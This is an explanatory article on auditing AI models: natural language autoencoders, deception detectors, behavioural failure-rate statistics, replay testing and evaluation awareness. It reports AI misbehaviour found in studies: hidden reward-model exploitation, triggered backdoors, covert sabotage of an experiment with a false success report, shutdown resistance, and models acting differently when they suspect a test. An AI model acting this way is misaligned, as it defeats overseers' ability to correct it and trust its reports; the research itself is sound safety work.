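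The method helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

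The model seemed to persistently represent the user as someone who really spoke that language. The researchers suspected malformed training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Proving that these examples caused the fault would require retraining the model without them, but finding them gave the developers a specific problem to fix. The researchers found it without estimating how often the model would switch languages.

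Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for unstated evaluation awareness. They used the resulting percentages to compare tests, not as calibrated probabilities.

### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave natural language autoencoders to an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained, for an earlier auditing experiment, to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. Reward models score an AI model's replies during training. The biases came from an invented research paper and included a preference for chocolate in recipes. The agent had to discover why the target had its odd habits, not just list them.

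Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the cause in 12–15% of runs when it had the autoencoder but no access to the target's training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked the addition to known reward-model biases.

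A 12% success rate per run may be enough if the auditor can easily rule out wrong answers. If runs are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 finds the cause is $1 - 0.88^{20}$, or 92%. At 3% per run, it would be 46%. But the auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, so this argument assumes that hypotheses can be confirmed.

The absence of training data matters because the human auditors in the original experiment had a dataset containing obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had pointed out this weakness, which made some of the winning methods little more than an elaborate search. The autoencoder worked without any such documents to find. It also raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the target's training data. It gave no benefit when the agent could search only the part that contained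 the invented documents, because searching alone then worked well.

The researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because they knew from earlier work which layer represented reward-model bias. Autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly address this problem by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers at once. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this recovered some secret words that the standard version had often missed.

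They also tested whether descriptions can reveal knowledge that a model has but can't report. Qwen3-8B read essays, blog posts and extracts from old books, and had to identify the essay writer's native language, the blogger's age group or the book's period. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. An auditor with access to a stronger model may therefore have less need to examine a weaker one's activations.

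### False details

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more reliable about themes than about names and quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. So they look for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other means.

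The training method does little to discourage false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that training does not penalise the verbaliser for a false addition if the reconstructor still produces the same activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a monitor that scored competing accounts of an activation ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the competitor was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the monitor ranked the true one higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

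Longer training may make this problem worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard method makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which keeps the gain in usefulness and limits the growth in false details. Bazzani and Mossing had some success with a simpler remedy, a short final stage of training in which a judging model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judging model throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

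All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors are more interested in claims about why the model did something. Bazzani and Mossing tested claims of this kind by giving Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the description alone whether the mark had misled the model.

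Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an earlier study in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If this holds more widely, the descriptions can suggest what a model is representing but are poor at predicting what it will do when the prompt changes.

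### The case for incomplete understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that methods with gaps like these can still be worth using. It notes that researchers have extracted a hidden goal, worked out what a model learned from fine-tuning and helped explain the causes of deceptive behaviour, all with a very incomplete understanding of the models. The team thinks networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. It attributes the successes so far to researchers concentrating on the legible structure.

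Qualitative knowledge may be enough to find an objective that affects much of what a model does. It is less promising for ruling out rare failures, which could come from the messy part of the model.

The team prefers practical tests partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it couldn't tell how useful a better but still imperfect reconstruction was, or how small the error had to be for a given purpose. The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders. An auditor who knows that one accounts for 70% of the variance still doesn't know whether to believe a particular sentence it produces.

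The team learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on tasks. It had expected classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were, however, good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. When it investigated why a model resisted shutdown, for example, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough.

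Critics worry that this approach favours good scores over understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, so researchers who judge both by the same score may abandon work that teaches them something about the model but doesn't beat a good prompt. Natural language autoencoders illustrate the concern because they can improve an audit without helping researchers understand the model much better. The verbaliser is itself a black box, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might describe reasoning that isn't in the activation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks completely, partly because this would make it much easier to work out what is going on inside a model. It also cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful.

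DeepMind's team accepts part of the criticism. It thinks some researchers should continue with ambitious reverse engineering and warns against optimising too hard for any one test. For example, a lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions could score very well and still miss real deception. For most hidden behaviours, auditors can guard against this kind of failure by checking what the model does. Deception is harder to check because the test may be wrong about which examples are deceptive.

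### Confirming a hypothesis

Many hypotheses are easy to check once someone has thought of them. If auditors suspect that a model is biased against AI regulation, they can ask it about a range of laws. AuditBench leaves out this checking. The agent always names ten behaviours, and a judge who knows the answer looks for a match. A real auditor would have to test all ten to confirm the right one and rule out the others.

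Auditors can also compare evidence from different tools. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model used it but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on that, though its behaviour could look like deception. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. A separate method, which traces how individual features influence the output, also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

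A model's objective is harder to find when the model may be hiding it on purpose. The model could behave well whenever it suspects a test, so good behaviour wouldn't rule out a hidden objective. A detector that could identify deception from activations would help, but researchers need a way to tell whether it works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, where a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they think the field doesn't yet have the examples it needs.

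Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex, which is part of the difficulty. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues ask which is the better comparison for a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present, like the backdoored models that inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If such a model is only responding to a cue, a probe that detects its backdoor might not detect strategic deception.

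Role-play creates a similar problem. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied about the breach, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job someone writing such prompts was likely to have, it often answered AI researcher or engineer, in many cases one working on safety. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

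A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. In the honesty test, by contrast, models almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing.

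Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and conclude that none is enough. Researchers could look for any statement that a model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to work out what it believes and how to treat role-play. They could label examples by reading the model's written reasoning, but this would miss deception that the model doesn't write down. They could also train a model to deceive, as in the experiment where two models denied having the same hidden goal and the researchers knew which one was lying. But Smith and colleagues argue that the motives and beliefs of a specially trained model are about as hard to establish as those of any other.

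An auditor may still be able to use a detector whose accuracy is unknown. If the detector flags a transcript, the auditor can make small changes to the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what other people would believe. Changing the model's internals can also provide evidence. In a toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. The model gave odd numbers more often with this vector than with a random vector.

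That is good evidence that the reward influenced the answers, though the effect was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. The evidence doesn't show what share of deceptive acts a detector would catch, which a developer would need to know before using the detector as a monitor.

### When an audit finds nothing

If an audit finds no hidden objective, either there isn't one or the auditors missed it. To judge which is more likely, a developer needs to know how often the same audit finds hidden objectives in models that have them.

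Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this for the audits that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company without hiding it, along with two harmless models. They identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. A model that tried to hide its sabotage would also be harder to catch.

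AuditBench can be used to estimate how much an unsuccessful audit should reassure a developer. The calculation is the same as for the hypothetical team that searched part of a model for a deception circuit, but with the audit's detection rate in place of the share of the model searched. The table again starts from an invented probability of 10%. It uses three detection rates from the benchmark and assumes an audit finds nothing in a harmless model.

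| Audit | Detection rate | Probability of a hidden behaviour if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool, models trained on conversations with KTO | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Average tool, models trained on documents without KTO | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| Best tool, models trained on documents without KTO | 86.6% | 1.5% |

Repeating an audit will reduce the probability further only if the runs don't all fail for the same reason. For example, more runs are unlikely to help if none of them tries the situation that triggers the behaviour. Natural language autoencoders write up to about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token, so auditors can apply them to only part of a long transcript and may also miss the important passage.

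People who favour qualitative methods can accept all this, because an audit can be good at finding problems even if it can't show that there are none. But a developer who wants to count an unsuccessful audit as evidence of safety needs to know the audit's detection rate. The developer can measure this rate on models with known hidden behaviours, without having to derive it from a mechanism. The estimate will be too high if real hidden objectives are harder to find than the ones researchers planted.

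## Whether testing behaviour already gives the numbers

The argument for testing a model from outside is that harm comes from what the model does, and a count of failures includes those caused by mechanisms nobody has discovered. Black-box tools also did better than white-box tools at finding hidden behaviours in AuditBench. If a safety team can find a behaviour and measure its rate from outside, it has little reason to derive the rate from the model's internals.

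The count predicts what happens after release only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive from users, the behaviour is common enough to turn up in the sample, and the model acts the same way in testing as in use.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. For $n$ trials,

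$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To get the bound down to one failure in those ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials, three times as many as the uses themselves.

This assumes that the developer would recognise every failure, which is doubtful for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated audit to search about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to ChatGPT users for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found none. To allow for missed failures, they assumed that the audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and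 that there were no more than ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, the audit had a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A flawless search of the same sample would have lowered that threshold to about 1 in 230,000.

Harmful answers can also be rare among the many replies a model might give to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they generated one reply to each by always choosing the most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

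Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They used a steering vector to make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies more often. Then they corrected for the steering by weighting each harmful reply according to how likely the original model was to write it:

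$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of replies, $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of reply $x_i$ under the original and unsafe models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. If 100 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe model were harmful and their weights averaged 0.001, the estimate would be $0.1 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed a twentieth to a tenth as many samples as plain counting.

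Importance sampling of this kind isn't purely black-box, because the steering requires access to activations, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism behind the harmful replies. The steering vector only has to make those replies more common, and the risk estimate still comes from sampling. The method's main limitation is that it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a prompt could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer also needs to know which prompts users will write.

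### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from a few unusually effective prompts, which a small test will probably miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how effective those prompts will be. For each prompt in the test, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives them information even from prompts that have never produced a failure.

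They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the top of the distribution will often lie close to a straight line if the probabilities are put on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that

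$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score of $Q(n)$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of $n$.

The equation implies that $\log Q(n)$ moves towards zero by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero. If it does so again with each tenfold increase, it will be about −2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict these higher probabilities from a test in which no prompt had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure.

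In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst prompt. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

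Those forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, closer to in-context learning, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. They forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst system prompt. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

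The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their prompts in response to the model would break that assumption. The line also depends on only ten scores, so one unusual prompt can change its slope. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to the billions of prompts that popular models receive, but they haven't shown that it does. Extrapolating the line also can't account for a mechanism that responds only to kinds of prompts missing from the test.

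### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations as inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

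Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, where a large change is a rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Replay's forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). That is accurate enough for many decisions, unless the rate is close to the threshold for acting.

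However, replay's average score was no better than that of simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had, though replay came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The guess was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues registered this comparison in advance and fixed their forecasts before they saw the outcomes, although they improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

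The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 with the same model, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment, not from a change in what users wrote. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

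This is encouraging for black-box testing, because engineers can improve an environment without learning anything about a model's mechanisms. But the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts. A failure rate therefore depends on a model's users and instructions as well as on the model itself, and the developer has to keep measuring it.

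Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files, websites and accounts that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. When they asked another model to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

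*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar method for screening customer-service agents. The method found faults such as failed tool calls, but it couldn't test how the real back-end systems would behave because it replaced every tool that could change a record with an imitation. It was meant to help developers choose which versions to try on customers, not to reproduce what would happen in those trials.

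Replay also depends on having real conversations, which mostly belong to AI companies. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Replay can't find behaviour that the old conversations don't bring out. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and still uses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for rarer dangers.

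### Inventing situations

For behaviour that ordinary conversations rarely provoke, such as sabotage, researchers have to invent the situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent works for a laboratory that is about to run an experiment the agent has objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The ten other models never did, but 20 runs without sabotage are compatible with a rate of up to 14% for each model.

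These rates apply only to the invented situation. To forecast behaviour in deployment from the rate of 11 in 20, a developer would need to know how often agents will face similar situations. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while trying it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version that would have made it misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. That average has the same limitation, because it depends on which scenarios the researchers chose.

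### Explaining shutdown resistance from outside

Testing can also help explain a behaviour. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, which looked like a possible sign of a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated this without interpretability tools.

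The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. The third problem came with a message that fetching the next one would shut the machine down. The model fetched it straight away, accepting the shutdown, in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team added a warning that this might happen and an instruction to comply, the figure rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model had conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority.

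To test that explanation, the team added that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved the same way in 500 runs of each of these three versions.

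The result is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in this experiment, and the team got it without identifying an internal mechanism. It doesn't show that clear instructions work in general. Even in the same setting, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models with other prompts. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. DeepMind's team also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own.

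Critics questioned how much the explanation had settled. One wrote that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what safety researchers have long feared, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Developers can add an instruction for each case they discover, but they can't list every harmful action that might help a model finish a task. A member of the team replied that following an instruction to complete one task was enough to explain the results, and that they were no evidence of a more general drive to survive. Both sides could accept the experiment's figures, but they disagreed about what the model would do in other situations, which the experiment hadn't tested.

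### Arguments against predicting from mechanisms

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability think it will never supply useful predictions. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn in AI Frontiers that short explanations miss rare cases. They argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, and that if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job.

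Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind spent months finding components of its Chinchilla model that were involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

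That judgement dates from May 2025, and it now looks too harsh. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders to find the faulty training data that probably made a model reply in the wrong language. A better answer to the argument about length is that it applies only to explanations a person must be able to hold in mind. The explanations that ARC is looking for don't have to be readable by people. An explanation can also lead an auditor to a hidden objective without covering every rare case.

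Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument also supports black-box testing less than it may seem. If the danger lies in rare cases, 3,000 trials will probably miss them too. And representation engineering, which they favour, is a white-box method.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that the most efficient way to predict what an advanced AI system will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment. The argument is based on computational irreducibility, an idea the essay borrows from ecology. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state with a simpler model and the only way to find out is to let it run. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists can't do the same for an invasive species because the outcome depends on too many interactions.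 According to the essay, advanced AI systems will be more like ecosystems.

The essay says that simplified models can make predictions, but that these will probably be limited and will usually give the direction of an effect without its size. A model of voting might predict that turnout rises in a national crisis, but not by how much. If the same is true of AI systems, researchers can hope for qualitative mechanistic knowledge but should get their numbers from testing.

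A reader named Erik replied that knowledge of a system's internals can support important predictions even if nobody can predict its exact actions. Someone who roughly understands how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will probably win without knowing which moves it will make. Similarly, researchers might find that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment and that the result affects much of what it does. The essay's author agreed that this was possible in principle but remained somewhat pessimistic.

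Erik's reply is also relevant to failure rates, which are averages over many runs. Averages can be predictable when single cases aren't. The essay's own example is that physicists can relate the temperature and pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is. So even if nobody can predict a model's next reply without running it, someone might be able to calculate how often its replies will be harmful. The argument from irreducibility doesn't rule out such a calculation, though it gives no reason to think anyone will find one. The argument also comes with a recommendation to run the system in the exact environment of interest, which a developer can't do before release.

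### Whether the model acts the same in a test

Developers can partly address unrealistic inputs and rare failures by replaying real conversations, extrapolating from the worst prompts or drawing more samples. These methods are not enough if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural safety measures may not catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal.

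Tests that replay real conversations are harder for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9–100% of conventional tests as tests. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. But developers need invented situations most for behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to measure in real conversations, so the numbers for the most serious failures tend to come from the tests that models recognise most easily.

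Recognising a possible test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after a warning. A model that treats a situation as a game may misbehave more than it would if it treated the situation as real, so a developer can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

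OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulate an AI laboratory to see whether models will sabotage safety research, and they separately measure whether the models can tell such a simulation from real use.

Running more trials may not help much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 3,000 trials, it would mistake about 30 for real use, and the chance that it behaves well in all 30 is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. The developer would probably see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, when it is 1 in 100. If the model recognised every test, the developer could not learn how often it fails in use even from 30 million trials.

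## Correcting behavioural results when a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is in a test. To see how it distorts a measured failure rate, suppose that a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and mistakes a share $d$ of real uses for tests. It misbehaves at a rate $m_a$ when it takes the situation for a test and at a rate $m_u$ when it doesn't. Testing then measures $r\,m_a + (1-r)\,m_u$, while the rate in real use is $d\,m_a + (1-d)\,m_u$. The difference is

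$$\text{measured} - \text{real} = (r-d)(m_a - m_u)$$

The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula, so running more trials can't reduce the error. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. It misbehaves 8% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. It will then misbehave 8% of the time in real use, but only about 0.8% of the time in testing. With 100,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval will be 0.75% to 0.86%, far below the real rate. If $m_a$ is greater than $m_u$, testing overstates the risk instead.

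A developer could discard the trials in which the model says it is in a test, but this works only if the model always says so. If the model in the example mentions its suspicion half the time, discarding those trials raises the measured rate from 0.8% to about 1.5%. Developers sometimes give up on the test. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised the tests even when it didn't say so.

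### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had tried to correct for the problem in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it said the situation looked like a test. The scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training.

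The researchers looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety were more active in the final version on tests of misalignment. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the measurements couldn't reflect its later remarks about being tested.

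They also exaggerated the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they replaced each of the newer model's scores $s_{\text{new}}$ with

$$s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ is the older model's score. With $\alpha = 1$, the exaggerated model called one scenario a test although Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. This suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already leaning towards that conclusion.

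To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers tried 14 steering vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. These included the four that had become more active and six others, such as features for fantasy and for living in a simulation. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt announced a fictional scenario and the second a real one. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the "real" ones from the "fictional" ones. While the model worked through a scenario, they shifted its activations at every token away from "fictional" and towards "real".

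All 14 vectors made the model less likely to say that it was in a test. With the most effective vectors, it misbehaved in 8–9% of the scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same size as the ten chosen for their meaning. The random features reduced stated awareness by less and never led to misbehaviour, so a strong disturbance alone wasn't enough to cause it. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same size.

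They chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that did not garble the model's writing, and excluded any transcripts that were still garbled. They used one strength for all the features and one scaling factor for all the prompt-pair vectors, and had to steer less strongly in longer conversations. They did not report how the misbehaviour rate changed with steering strength, so it is unclear whether the rate had levelled off at 8–9% or would have kept rising.

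The effect also depended on the test:

| Test | Runs in which the model said it was a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
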